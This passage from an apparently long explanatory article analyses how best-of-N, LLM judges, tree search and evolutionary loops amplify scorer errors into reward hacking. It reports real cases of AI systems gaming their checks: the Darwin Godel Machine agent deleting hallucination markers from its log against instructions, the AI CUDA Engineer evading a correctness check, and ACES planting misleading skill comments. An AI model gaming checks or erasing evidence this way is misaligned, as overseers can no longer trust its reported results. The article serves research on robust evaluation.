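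More draws do not change this mix, only make it more likely that something passes. For the weaker proposer, the chance that at least one draw passes rises from 7% with one draw to 51% with ten and 99.9% with a hundred. The share of problems it solves rises from 2% toward 29% and levels off there, after which extra draws add nothing of value.

In general, the odds that a passing patch is correct equal the proposer's odds of writing a correct patch divided by the false-pass rate. The table shows the resulting ceiling for a few combinations.

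| Share of patches that are correct | 5% of wrong patches pass | 2.5% pass | 1% pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% | 91% | 96% |
| 4% | 45% | 63% | 81% |
| 2% | 29% | 45% | 67% |

Starting from the bottom left, halving the false-pass rate and doubling the proposer's accuracy each raise the ceiling to about 45%, so the replacement test does not single out one part. A test suite that is good enough for a strong proposer may be useless for a weak one.

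Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming problems. They used the original unit tests as the scorer and the much larger test suites of the extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, for the true score. For almost every model, they drew at least 200 programs per HumanEval problem and 50 per MBPP problem.

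Models that did worse on a single attempt also had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed. Many of the weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, a strong model at the time, no matter how many attempts they had. Stroebl and colleagues suggest that weaker models understand the problems less well and so write more fragile code. That may be true, but by the arithmetic above, the same pattern would appear even if every model's wrong programs passed equally often, so the correlation alone does not show that a weak model's mistakes are harder to catch.

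Most of the effect came from a subset of problems with poor tests. The researchers read ten of the wrong programs that had passed. One was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but converted decimals to whole numbers, which the original tests missed because they contained only whole numbers. Others failed on an empty list or ran too slowly on large inputs. These are ordinary bugs, which shows that reranking can exploit a scorer's errors without any model trying to cheat.

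Across a whole benchmark, the share of submitted patches that are correct does fall with more draws, because problems differ in difficulty. Suppose the proposer writes correct patches 20% of the time on half of the problems and 2% of the time on the other half. With one draw per problem, 71% of the passing patches are correct, since most passes come from the easier half. With hundreds of draws, every problem yields a passing patch, and the share of correct ones drops to 56%. But the share of problems with a correct submission rises from 11% to 56%, so the extra draws do harm only if submitting a wrong patch is worse than submitting nothing.

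A wrong program that passes the tests is often worse than no program, and Stroebl and colleagues included this in their scoring. They gave one point for a correct program, nothing if no program passed, and a penalty of up to eight points for a wrong program that passed. With a penalty of four points, the best limit was five draws or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they compared, even though they treated computation as free. With a high enough penalty, the best number of draws was zero. When the penalty was small, the best limit was much higher for some models, and they could not explain why the models differed so much.

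These models and problems are simple by current standards, but the arithmetic applies to any proposer and any pass-or-fail test. The study's setup favored reranking in one respect, because people wrote the tests. An agent working on a new problem often has to use tests that a model wrote, which may also reject correct code.

Some scorers predict test results instead of running the tests. In *SWE-World*, a scorer of this kind helped raise a coding agent from 55.0% to 68.2%. It is a language model that reads the patch, the relevant code and the tests, writes the test report it predicts, and then passes or fails the patch. Its input also includes the reference fix for the bug, which a deployed agent would not have, so 68.2% probably overstates how well this kind of scorer would work in practice.

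### LLM judges

An LLM judge can grade work for which no tests exist, but its grades are coarse and noisy. In an example from Kwok and colleagues, an agent had to speed up a slow database query without changing its output. In one attempt, the agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish, then compared its output with the new query's. In another, the agent never made that comparison on the real database, and its query was wrong. The judge reliably identified this flaw in its written reasoning but described it mildly.

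On a scale of 1 to 5, the judge gave the two attempts the same grade in 88 of 100 repetitions and preferred the correct one in the other 12. Averaging over the probabilities of all five grades eliminated the ties, and the correct attempt then won 69 times and lost 31. With 20 grades, it won 77 times and lost 23. Breaking the original ties at random would have produced about 56 correct choices, so the finer scores did contain information, but they also turned some ties into mistakes.

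Repeating the evaluation helps a little. On pairs of successful and failed attempts at Terminal-Bench tasks, averaging 16 evaluations raised the judge's accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%. Asking the judge separately about the task's requirements, the output format and signs of errors raised accuracy to 78.3%.

Averaging removes only the error that varies between repetitions. If a judge makes the same error on a candidate every time, as the scorer did with the rare harmful patch in the worked example, best-of-N is just as likely to choose that candidate as before.

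Kwok and colleagues' scorer raised the success rate on Terminal-Bench from 83.1% to 86.5% by choosing among five attempts by GPT-5.5. A perfect scorer would have reached 92.1%, so theirs captured a little over a third of the possible gain. On SWE-bench Verified, where it chose among one attempt from each of three models, it raised the rate from 76.1% to 78.2%, about a quarter of the gain a perfect scorer would have made by reaching 84.4%.

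Changing how the judge's comparisons are organized made less difference. With the same judge and the same 20 candidates per task, comparing every candidate with a single front-runner gave a success rate of 65.8% and comparing every pair gave 67.4%, against 52.6% for an unselected attempt. Both procedures still choose the candidate with the best record, so this is little evidence about rules that apply less selection pressure.

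### Adding a critic

A model may judge an answer more accurately after reading an argument against it. In 2026 Arcadia Alignment, a research organization, tested this with a form of debate where one model proposes an answer, another attacks it, and a weaker model judges. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each of 28 questions and 50 critiques of each solution. Ten questions came from LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. The other 18 came from ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual grid puzzles, and miniF2F, a set of math problems that require proofs in the formal language Lean. The judge, Qwen3.6-35B, answered "yes" or "no" to whether a solution was correct, and the probability of "yes" was the solution's score.

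With no critic, raising N from 1 to 20 increased the judge's scores on the coding questions but lowered the accuracy of the selected solutions, which is reward hacking in the strict sense. On ARC-AGI, the same increase in N raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Both used the same proposer, judge and selection rule, so a scorer that is safe to select on in one domain may not be safe in another. The experiment does not show why the results differed.

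Adding a critique before the judge's verdict recovered the accuracy lost on the coding questions and lowered the judge's scores. The stored solutions and the selection rule stayed the same, so only the scorer changed. In terms of the regret bound, the critique reduced the scorer's error and did not affect coverage.

When the researchers gave the proposer a larger thinking budget to match the length of the debate, the debate still did better on coding and ARC-AGI, so the extra text does not fully explain its gains. On the Lean proofs, the larger budget did better. Adding a round in which the proposer answers the critic helped on coding and ARC-AGI but lowered accuracy on Lean.

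Replacing an ordinary critique with the most damaging of ten, meaning the one that lowered the judge's score the most, made no measurable difference to overall accuracy. A follow-up analysis found that averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques had a large effect, while picking the most damaging critique had very little, except on coding with a rebuttal round. The benefit of averaging fits Kwok and colleagues' finding that repeated evaluation reduces noise. Stronger critics might still help a little, since sampling noise would have hidden small improvements.

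On one coding problem, the judge's score depended on the critique. The task was to find the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point on a tree with several equal arms. The proposer guessed a formula from the one worked sample in the problem. A weak critique checked a few small cases, concluded that the formula matched them, and left the score at 0.59. A stronger critique claimed that the correct answer for two arms of length one was 4, where the formula gives 6, and lowered the score to 0.

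The correct answer in that case is 5, because it takes one step to reach the first end and four more on average to cross to the other. Both the formula and the critique's arithmetic are wrong. The judge responded to a specific counterexample without verifying it, and a confident false counterexample might lead it to reject a correct program in the same way. On another coding question, where the critics could not find a working counterexample, optimizing the critic reduced accuracy.

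The results have other limitations. The sample is small, and the researchers chose questions that Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly 5% to 60% of the time, although trends were similar on 30 more questions picked at random from those it sometimes got right. The proposer and critic ran with reasoning off, and the researchers did not test other prompts for them. The judge normally answered with a single word. Letting it reason first improved accuracy on the coding questions when there was no critic, but changed little otherwise.

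### Scorers that gather evidence

A judge that only reads a transcript has to infer from the agent's own record whether the work succeeded. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that the resulting scores can be too close together to separate candidates. It applied Kwok and colleagues' method, with gpt-5.6-luna as the judge, to 36 Terminal-Bench tasks, each with five attempts, some successful and some not. Of the 180 scores, 139 fell between 0.45 and 0.55. The median gap between a task's two highest scores was 0.049, and the gap was below 0.02 for 14 tasks.

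Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, but a little noise can reverse that order when the gaps are this small. The judge, gpt-5.6-luna, picked a successful attempt on 24 of the 36 tasks. It does not provide the probabilities of its grades, so the scorer had to use the written grades alone, which made the method less effective. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which does provide the probabilities, the method succeeded on about 28 tasks.

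Sun and colleagues built a scorer that examines the finished work directly. One model turns the record of the attempt into a list of claims. Another writes acceptance criteria from the task description without seeing the attempt, so the agent can't narrow the goal to something like passing the tests it was given. Other models challenge the criteria, design checks, run them in a copy of the final environment and review the results. A conventional program combines the results into a verdict that ranges from "verified" to "refuted", and it never counts a crashed or missing check as a pass.

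This scorer succeeded on 30 of the 36 tasks, only about two more than the better version of the judge. That count is generous because when several attempts tied for the best verdict, the task counted as a success if any of them was correct, whereas a working agent has to submit just one. The checks are also slow, taking tens of minutes per attempt, while each of the judge's comparisons takes seconds.

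Running an agent's code can reveal errors that neither a transcript nor a benchmark's tests would show. One task asks for a fast routine that finds the largest eigenvalue of a small matrix and its eigenvector. The benchmark passed a program that uses a shortcut formula for two-by-two matrices, but the verifier tried 4,083 inputs and found one, with entries as large as 5.4 × 10²³ in magnitude, for which rounding error makes the program return a wrong eigenvector. The benchmark missed this because its correctness tests use only one random matrix of each size, and its speed test doesn't check the answers.

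Sun and colleagues call this program an instance of reward hacking, but it is a single program with a rounding bug on extreme inputs, which is closer to an ordinary false pass. It also complicates the comparison of scorers, because the benchmark's tests decide which attempts count as correct, so a verifier that rightly rejects such a program gets no credit.

The same system can return failed checks to an agent that is still working. With this feedback, an agent solved 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks, up from 63. It also solved 45 of 50 tasks, up from 37, in CyberGym, which asks for inputs that crash vulnerable software, and 11 of 12 public problems, up from 8, in the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. The researchers ran each task only once per condition. Because the feedback changes what the proposer writes, these gains do not measure the quality of selection alone.

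The six tasks on which selection failed illustrate this scorer's typical errors. On two of them, it accepted a failed attempt after checking it against material the agent had produced, such as a database the agent had repaired. On two others, it rejected the only successful attempt because it read a requirement too literally. For example, it rejected a video-processing program for importing a standard Python module when the task had named only three libraries. On the last two, the decisive checks could not run, in one case because they needed an image-segmentation model that the test environment could not support.

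Using a stronger model in every role fixed some of the mistakes. On a document-ranking task, the original verifier had used the agent's own incorrect ranking as the standard for judging attempts and had refuted a correct attempt because of a gap in the record. With the stronger model, the verifier put a correct attempt first. But it still verified the repaired database and rejected the program with the extra import. Sampling more attempts would make errors like the database one more likely to decide the outcome, because a single attempt that supplies its own evidence can earn the top verdict.

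## Tree search: selecting at every step

Tree search applies a scorer to unfinished work, usually many times per task. This lets an agent drop a bad start instead of completing it. But each choice also affects what the proposer writes next, so a scoring error at the second step affects every later step.

### Beam search

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, describe step-level beam search, the simplest version:

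1. The proposer writes K possible first steps.
2. The scorer rates them, and the selection rule keeps the b highest-rated.
3. The proposer writes K/b continuations of each path it still has, which brings the total back to K.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until all b paths are complete solutions.

With K = 64 and b = 8, the search discards 56 of 64 partial solutions at every step and never returns to them. With b = 1, it follows a single path and is called greedy. If each path has only one continuation, there is nothing to prune, and choosing among the finished solutions is ordinary best-of-N.

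The scorer may be a process reward model, which rates whether each step is correct, or an outcome value model, which estimates the chance that a partial solution will end in the right answer. Their scores can differ because a correct step may not make the right answer more likely.

Beam search compares only paths of the same length. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) defines best-first search as expanding the highest-scoring unfinished path anywhere in the tree. This lets the search return to an earlier branch, but it has to compare scores for solutions at different stages of completion.

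### What Monte Carlo tree search adds

Monte Carlo tree search records how many times it has visited each branch and the average score of the complete solutions found through it. In each round, the search walks down the tree to a promising leaf, and the proposer adds new steps there. The proposer then performs a rollout, writing the rest of a solution from one of those steps. Finally, the search scores the completed solution and updates the count and average for every branch on the path back to the root.

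A standard rule for walking down the tree picks the branch with the highest value of

average score + c · √(ln V / v),

where V is the number of visits to the parent, v is the number of visits to the branch, and c sets the weight on exploration. Suppose one branch averages 0.6 over 20 visits and another averages 0.5 over 2. With c = 0.5, their values are about 0.80 and 1.12, so the search tries the second branch next. A low early score therefore delays a branch without eliminating it.

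Some versions pass the best score back up the tree instead of the average, so they preserve rare scoring errors that averaging would dilute. If 19 rollouts through a branch score 0.3 and a faulty solution in one more is wrongly scored 1, the average is 0.335 but the maximum is 1.

### How the pressure accumulates

A greedy search that makes ten successive best-of-8 choices accumulates about 12 nats of KL divergence. By the best-of-N formula, each choice contributes log 8 − 7/8, or about 1.2 nats, and these contributions add because the probability of a whole solution is the product of the probabilities of its steps. A single best-of-N choice among complete solutions would need about 460,000 candidates to reach the same divergence. The search samples only 80 steps, as many as eight complete solutions contain.

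The calculation assumes that every solution has ten steps, that the search keeps one path, that the eight draws at each step are independent, and that their scores never tie. If scores can tie, 12 nats is only an upper bound. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) uses the same sum as an upper bound for text selected in blocks. A wider beam would need a different calculation, since keeping 8 of 64 paths is less selective than keeping one.

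Equal KL divergence does not imply an equal rise in score, let alone equal harm. Suppose that a solution's score is the sum of ten independent step scores, each normally distributed with variance 1. Ten best-of-8 choices raise the total by about 14.2 points on average. Choosing among eight complete solutions takes the same amount of sampling but raises it by only 4.5. Best-of-N would need about 170,000 complete solutions to match the search's average score, compared with 460,000 to match its KL divergence.

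The effect on reward hacking depends on the kind of error. Suppose one step in 1,000 is an exploit that always gets the top score. The greedy search draws 80 steps, so it has a 7.7% chance of sampling the exploit. Best-of-8 over complete solutions also draws 80 steps, so its risk is the same, while best-of-460,000 would be almost certain to find the exploit. The risk from this kind of error is predicted by the number of sampled steps rather than by KL divergence.

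Small, common scoring errors, by contrast, accumulate when search selects at every step. Suppose that 10% of steps have some feature that the scorer overrates, such as a confident tone, and that this feature outweighs everything else in the score. An unselected ten-step solution contains one such step on average, and the best of eight complete solutions contains about 2.5. The greedy search finds an overrated step at 57% of its choices, so its solution contains about 5.7. Search can therefore produce a combination of overrated steps that the proposer would almost never write in one attempt.

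### How search loses good paths

The opposite failure is to discard the paths that would have worked. If a search has a 90% chance of keeping at least one valid path at each step, its chance of still having one after ten steps is only 0.9¹⁰ = 35%. To reach 90% overall, it would need about a 99% chance at each step. These figures assume that the risk is the same at every step and that the search cannot go back.

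The 10% loss at each step may come from the proposer or the scorer. If one continuation in four is valid, eight draws contain no valid continuation 0.75⁸ = 10% of the time, and even a perfect scorer cannot help. If the proposer always supplies a valid continuation but the scorer ranks a bad one first 10% of the time, the result is the same 35%. More draws would solve the first problem but could worsen the second.

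Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, combine both causes in one model. They treat each score as the path's true value plus a bounded bias and independent normal noise. A greedy search fails when any path that can no longer succeed outscores every path that still can. If δₜ is a lower bound on the chance of failure at step t, given success so far, then the chance of surviving all T steps is at most

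(1 − δ₁)(1 − δ₂) … (1 − δ_T).

A weak proposer raises the risk because it generates fewer good paths that might score highly and more bad paths that might score highly because of a large error. Widening the beam to b paths helps because at least b bad paths must then outscore all the good ones before the search drops every good path. It helps less if the bad paths share an error. One overrated step can fill the beam with its continuations, which may all inherit the high rating.

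Backtracking weakens the assumption that losses are permanent. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives an algorithm that occasionally erases text it has generated, and proves that, under a particular model of scorer error, backtracking in this way keeps errors from growing as the text gets longer.

### Search against repeated sampling

Yu and colleagues tested beam search with two proposers, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, on grade-school word problems (GSM8K) and competition math problems (MATH). They compared the b solutions from a beam search with b independent samples, counting a problem as solved if any of the b was correct. The results therefore measure the pool success rate and do not depend on a final choice.

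Search led at one sample but trailed at 32. On GSM8K with a process reward model, it started more than 20 percentage points ahead, had lost its lead by 16 samples, and finished about 5 points behind. On MATH, it finished about 20 points behind with an outcome value model and nearly 30 behind with a process reward model. Search drew eight candidates for every path it kept, so it generated about eight times as many steps and still finished behind.

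The gap was widest on hard problems. With DeepSeekMath and the outcome value model, search with 32 samples trailed by 3 points on the easiest level of MATH and by 24 on the hardest. When the training data left out the hardest level, the gap on that level grew to 33 points.

To find the cause, the researchers examined searches that used the outcome value model and kept 8 of 64 paths. They completed each partial path 4 times on GSM8K and 16 times on MATH, and called it valid if any completion reached the right answer. Selection accounted for 77–89% of failed searches, in which the search had valid paths at some step but kept none of them. Generation accounted for the other 11–23%, in which the proposer supplied no valid path at some step.

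These shares depend on how the researchers identified valid paths. A path with a 5% chance of success would fail in all 16 completions 44% of the time, and a path with faulty reasoning could reach the right answer by luck. A proposer that wrote more valid paths would probably have prevented some selection failures too, because selection failed most often when valid paths were rare among the candidates.

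Yu and colleagues got more direct evidence by changing the selection rule. Instead of always keeping the top-scoring paths, they drew paths at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be picked. In the most random version, the share of selection stages that kept a valid path rose by 1.6 percentage points on GSM8K, 6.1 on MATH and 11.2 on problems from levels missing from the training data. If the scores lie between 0 and 1, as estimated probabilities should, the best-rated path in that version was at most about 10% more likely to be picked at each draw than the worst-rated one. Nearly uniform selection therefore kept a valid path more often than taking the top scores did. This may be because the top-scoring paths resembled one another and so tended to fail together.

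The study measured how often search wrongly discards good paths, but not how often it promotes paths that exploit the scorer. Measuring that would require checking whether the winners' scores rose while their quality fell. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) separates the two kinds of error in a system that can decline to answer. Rejecting a correct partial solution may lead to an unnecessary "I don't know", while accepting a faulty one may lead to a wrong answer. A beam search cannot decline to answer. It fills every place in the beam, so once it has discarded all the good paths, it returns a bad one, even if that path was not designed to exploit the scorer.

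The difference matters a great deal for safety, because a search that promotes exploits can produce behaviour the proposer would rarely show by itself, while one that prunes good paths wastes effort and gives ordinary wrong answers, much like those the proposer would give unaided. Yu and colleagues' 77–89% figure is strong evidence that their scorers limited the benefit of search, but it doesn't estimate how often search causes reward hacking.

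### Whether newer scorers change the result

In later comparisons, search mostly does about as well as best-of-N but uses more compute. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compares these methods on 23 mathematics benchmarks, using one 7-billion-parameter proposer and its matching process reward model. Best-of-8 averaged 72.7%, beam search 71.9% and Monte Carlo tree search 71.2%, with no statistically significant difference. Greedy best-first search, which relies heavily on scores for unfinished solutions, averaged only 46.0%. At least one of the eight independent samples was correct on 79.8% of problems, so the proposer often generated correct answers that were not selected using the reward model's scores.

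The correlation between a step's score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. Cinquin and colleagues interpret the drop as a weakness of the scorer, but some drop is unavoidable. The outcome is still open at an early step, so even a perfect estimate of the chance of success would predict the final answer less well. Beam search still discards paths based on these less predictive early scores. The Monte Carlo version avoided this problem by using only the scores of completed solutions.

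Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Get Lost in the Trees*, found small gains from search. On MATH, best-of-N reached 35.2% with about 2,400 generated tokens per problem, beam search 37.8% with 6,500, and Monte Carlo tree search 37.4% with 59,000. They did not run best-of-N with as many tokens as the other two methods, so the extra computation may explain those methods' higher scores.

Joo and Klabjan compared standard beam search with best-of-N at equal numbers of parallel paths, using two small proposers, four benchmarks and two budgets. Beam search did better in 5 of the 16 cases, tied in 2 and did worse in 9. They then kept the proposer and scorer but changed the selection rule to favour high-scoring paths that differed from one another. On MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, this raised accuracy by 0.6 to 4.4 points over standard beam search. The new rule was best or tied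 for best in 14 of the 16 cases, although half of the cases used competition sets with only 30 problems each.

Changing what the step score measures can also make search worthwhile. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) argues that a step should earn credit for improving the chance of success. Suppose one path has a high chance of success but its latest step lowered that chance by 5 points, while another has a lower chance but its latest step raised it by 20. A scorer that uses only the chance of success may keep the first path and drop the second. The paper's scorer combines the chance of success with a measure of progress.

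They measure progress by how much a step helps a second policy, such as best-of-4 sampling from the same proposer. If the second policy is too strong, it can succeed from almost any point, so no step seems to matter. In a related training experiment, they rewarded a model for a strong policy's chance of success after each step, and the model learned only to rephrase the question. The strong policy could still solve the rephrased problem, so the step scored well without making any progress. Yu and colleagues could not detect this kind of step-level exploit in their study.

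With proposers of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on MATH, beam search using the new scorer was more than 8% more accurate than best-of-N with a scorer of complete solutions. It also had a higher pool success rate than independent sampling, the reverse of Yu and colleagues' result at 32 samples. With the 9-billion-parameter model, it matched the accuracy of beam search with the ordinary success estimate while using about one eighth of the computation. Only the scorer differs in this last comparison, so it is good evidence that search's poor results elsewhere come largely from what the step scores measure.

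In their 2026 survey, Wei and colleagues conclude that tree search works best where the final answer can be checked reliably, as in mathematics and programming. They cite typical gains of 10–40% over a single attempt with greedy decoding. Best-of-N also beats a single attempt in those areas, so the figure does not show how much of the gain comes from selecting at every step.

### Choosing single actions in terminal agents

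A terminal agent types commands into a computer. It can select among candidate commands before running one, but it often cannot undo the command afterwards, so the scorer has to predict what each command would do.

*Mid-Harness* (Kang, Hachiuma et al., 2026) tested this with TMAX-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model trained for terminal work. At every step, the model wrote several candidate actions and a scorer chose one to run. The researchers changed the scorer but kept the proposer the same. Without selection, the agent completed 50.0% of runs on TerminalBench-Lite, a set of roughly 100 tasks. The table shows its success rate with selection.

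| Scorer | 4 candidates | 8 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| TMAX-9B, choosing from a list | 49.3% | 51.0% |
| TMAX-9B, comparing pairs | 54.4% | 54.8% |
| TMAX-9B trained on GPT-5.6 Sol's judgments, comparing pairs | 55.4% | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, choosing from a list | 64.6% | 68.0% |

The first and last rows use the same proposer and the same method of choosing. With eight candidates, replacing the scorer raised success by 17 points. The 9-billion-parameter model was already generating useful commands but could not reliably pick them out. When it chose from a list of its own candidates, doubling their number barely helped.

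Runs could last up to 64 steps. By the earlier formula, a best-of-8 choice at every step could add up to 77 nats of KL divergence, compared with 10 nats for best-of-60,000 in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Success still rose, which shows that a large KL divergence need not do harm when the scorer is good. The experiment does not show whether success would eventually fall with many more candidates. Kang and colleagues point out that completing a task does not establish that the commands were safe.

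Training the small scorer on the stronger model's judgments made the two agree more often, but agreement was lower late in a run. They picked the same top action in 68% of cases in the first four turns and 54% in turns 17 to 32. About two thirds of the trained scorer's clear mistakes, as judged by another model, concerned what a command would do or whether it could run. These are errors about the computer's current state, which an agent changes as it works.

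Selecting at every step also uses many tokens. Comparing all pairs of eight actions took about 126,000 scorer tokens per run, while choosing from a list took about 600. *SWE-VERIFIER* reduces token use by scoring the first proposed action and generating alternatives only if that score is low. Skipping a comparison also removes the selection pressure at that step, but a bad action with a high score is then taken without being compared with alternatives.

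### Agents that check their own work

Many terminal agents also score their own work once they have a complete solution. They run tests or inspect files, then decide whether to stop or keep working. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) examined ten agents on Terminal-Bench in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* They used LLM judges to locate each agent's first complete solution, recreated the computer's state at that point, and ran the benchmark's official tests on it.

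The agents checked their work in 99.5% of cases. They detected 61% of wrong solutions and passed 90% of correct ones. Only 52% of the solutions that passed were correct, because wrong first solutions were common and many of them passed. When an agent detected an error, it repaired the solution 49% of the time.

Continuing to work after the first solution still raised the average success rate by 25 points. The self-checks were a much better reason to keep working than to stop. When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 93% of the time.

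These results concern whole solutions and do not measure how well the agents would choose among several actions, but they show why an agent's own approval is weak evidence. As with a test suite, a pass would be stronger evidence if the proposer were better. If six in ten first solutions were correct instead of roughly three in ten, about 78% of those that passed the same checks would be correct. But the better proposer's mistakes might be harder to detect, particularly if it misread a task and then wrote checks based on the same misreading.

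## Loops that feed selected candidates back to the proposer

An evolutionary loop shows a model the best of its earlier work and asks for something better. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, describe one that writes CUDA kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics processors. It starts from an archive holding one working kernel and repeats four steps:

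1. The system takes up to five correct kernels from the archive and puts them in a prompt, ordered from slowest to fastest.
2. Several language models write a total of eight new kernels from such prompts.
3. LLM judges pick the four that look most likely to work, and the system tests and times those four on real hardware.
4. The kernels and their results go into the archive, and the next round draws on them.

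Unlike best-of-N, these loops put earlier winners in later prompts, so new drafts tend to resemble whatever scored well. This improves the drafts when the scorer is sound, but if a candidate won because of a scoring error, the next prompt still presents it as an example to follow. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) classifies this as reward hacking at inference, because the model adapts through its context while its weights stay fixed.

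### How an exploit takes over

Suppose a loop writes 100 variants per round, five from each of 20 parents, and the 20 highest-scoring variants become the next parents. A variant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a particular exploit if its parent lacks it, and an 80% chance if its parent has it. Variants with the exploit always get the top score. The table starts from the round in which the exploit first appears and leaves out the few later times the model would find it independently.

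| Round | Parents with the exploit | Expected variants with the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 100 |
| 2 | 1 of 20 | 4 of 100 |
| 3 | 4 of 20 | 16 of 100 |
| 4 | 16 of 20 | 64 of 100 |
| 5 | 20 of 20 | 80 of 100 |

The number of candidates with the exploit quadruples each round because each parent that has it produces five variants, four of which keep it. Among 500 independent drafts, the exploit would appear 0.5 times on average.

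By the fifth round, a draft sampled without selection has an 80% chance of containing the exploit, compared with 0.1% under the original prompt. That change amounts to about 5 nats of KL divergence, roughly what best-of-400 sampling adds. Measuring only the selection within the latest round would miss this change.

Over 500 drafts, the loop and best-of-N have the same 39% chance of finding this exploit. But someone who spots it in a best-of-N pool can discard that candidate and take the runner-up, whereas in the loop most of the later work builds on it.

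If we apply the replacement test to this example, a proposer that finds the exploit half as often delays its first appearance from about round 10 to about round 20 on average, but the exploit then takes over just as fast. A corrected scorer removes the exploit within a round, because even in round 4 there are 36 clean variants to fill the 20 places.

The correction does not have to be perfect to stop the takeover. If a check catches the exploit 90% of the time, each parent that has it leaves 0.4 successors on average instead of 4, and the exploit dies out. Any catch rate above 75% is enough. This assumes that the check errs independently on each copy. If it misses the exploit every time, the exploit still takes over. A single copy that the check misses can also become the final answer.

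A loop can reach some exploits much more easily than best-of-N can. Suppose an exploit needs three separate changes, each of which appears in 1% of variants and raises the score. An independent draft has a one-in-a-million chance of containing all three, so 500 drafts have a 0.05% chance of including one that does. Because the scorer rewards partial progress toward the exploit, a loop that writes 100 variants per round, always from the current best, can collect the changes one by one, in any order. If variants keep their parent's changes, the loop has about a 93% chance of collecting all three within five rounds, which is also 500 drafts.

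### What real loops have exploited

AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's evolutionary coding agent, evolves programs against a scorer that the user supplies. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 67 mathematical problems, mostly by evolving search procedures instead of solutions. Each program runs for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and gets the score of the best mathematical object it finds. A single call to the language model can therefore start a search through millions of objects. This makes the system efficient, but also makes it likely that an error affecting one object in a million will turn up.

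They report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system found loopholes in the problem setup instead of genuine solutions. Some loopholes arose because scorers checked a condition on a whole function, such as being positive everywhere, at only a finite set of points. For example, cos(2000πx) equals 1 at every multiple of 0.001 and −1 halfway between them, so it would pass a check at those multiples. Others arose because setups relied on queries to cheap, unreliable language models.

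The best-known case is the AI CUDA Engineer, an earlier kernel-writing system that Sakana AI announced in February 2025, claiming speedups of 10 to 100 times. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that they were bogus. The system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let a number of kernels avoid the correctness check. After outside analysts failed to reproduce the speedups, Sakana acknowledged this in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

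Lange and colleagues at Sakana then looked for weaknesses in KernelBench, the benchmark that such systems usually optimize against. Their own loop reached an average speedup of 3.13 times on 200 of its tasks, but the average fell to 1.49 when they excluded the flawed ones. They excluded most of these because the reference code was needlessly slow. On one such task, multiplication by a diagonal matrix, the loop's kernel may be correct, but it ran 51 times faster than reference code that did not use the obvious shortcut. Other excluded tasks had outputs so close to zero, or so insensitive to the input, that an incorrect kernel could pass. The drop in average speedup therefore measures how much of the gain came from flawed tasks, not how many incorrect kernels passed.

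A later audit also found more kernels that were too narrow than kernels that gamed the tests. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) applied stricter checks to 213 kernels from Sakana's archive, and 43 failed for reasons other than numerical precision. Of these, 37 failed the check for handling other input shapes, and only one failed the check on output values.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes accounts of two cases from 2024 in which the scorer was itself a language model or classifier. The first system, ACES, wrote programming puzzles and tried to fill an archive with puzzles covering every combination of ten skills. An LLM labeler decided which skills each puzzle required. In a run that started from only three puzzles, the generator began adding comments that listed skills the code did not use. The labeler copied the skills from the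 comments, so most of the archive filled with simple puzzles labeled with skills they did not require. The developers fixed this by showing the labeler only the code.

The second system, Rainbow Teaming, evolved prompts meant to make a chatbot respond unsafely. It scored each prompt by a classifier's estimate of the probability that the response was unsafe. Over successive mutations the prompts became strange enough to confuse both the chatbot and the classifier, which began to rate safe responses as unsafe, so the archive filled with attacks that did not work. Replacing the classifier with a judge that compares responses made the system more resistant to this failure. In both cases the developers repaired the scorer and kept the evolutionary search.

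In the *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), the candidates are coding agents that rewrite their own code. One experiment tried to stop agents from reporting tool calls they had never made. The agent's code logged each real call with special markers, and the scorer searched the model's own text for those markers, which would appear there only if the model had imitated a logged call. One agent scored a perfect 2.0 by removing the markers from the log, although it had been told not to change them. Its model could still invent tool calls, but the scorer could no longer detect them. The best agent that addressed the problem honestly scored 1.67.

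The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they found this kind of exploit more often when they left it visible. Hiding the scorer evidently helps, but the perfect score shows that it is not enough. The markers were in code that the agent could edit, so a candidate could change the evidence used to judge it.

### Which exploits needed many rounds

The agent that removed the markers was only two modifications away from the starting agent. The exploit didn't require a long accumulation of small advantages, and a model asked for many independent rewrites might well have produced it. Rainbow Teaming seems more likely to have needed the loop, since its prompts drifted away from normal text through repeated mutation. ACES falls somewhere in between, because a single misleading comment is easy to write but filling an archive with them takes repetition.

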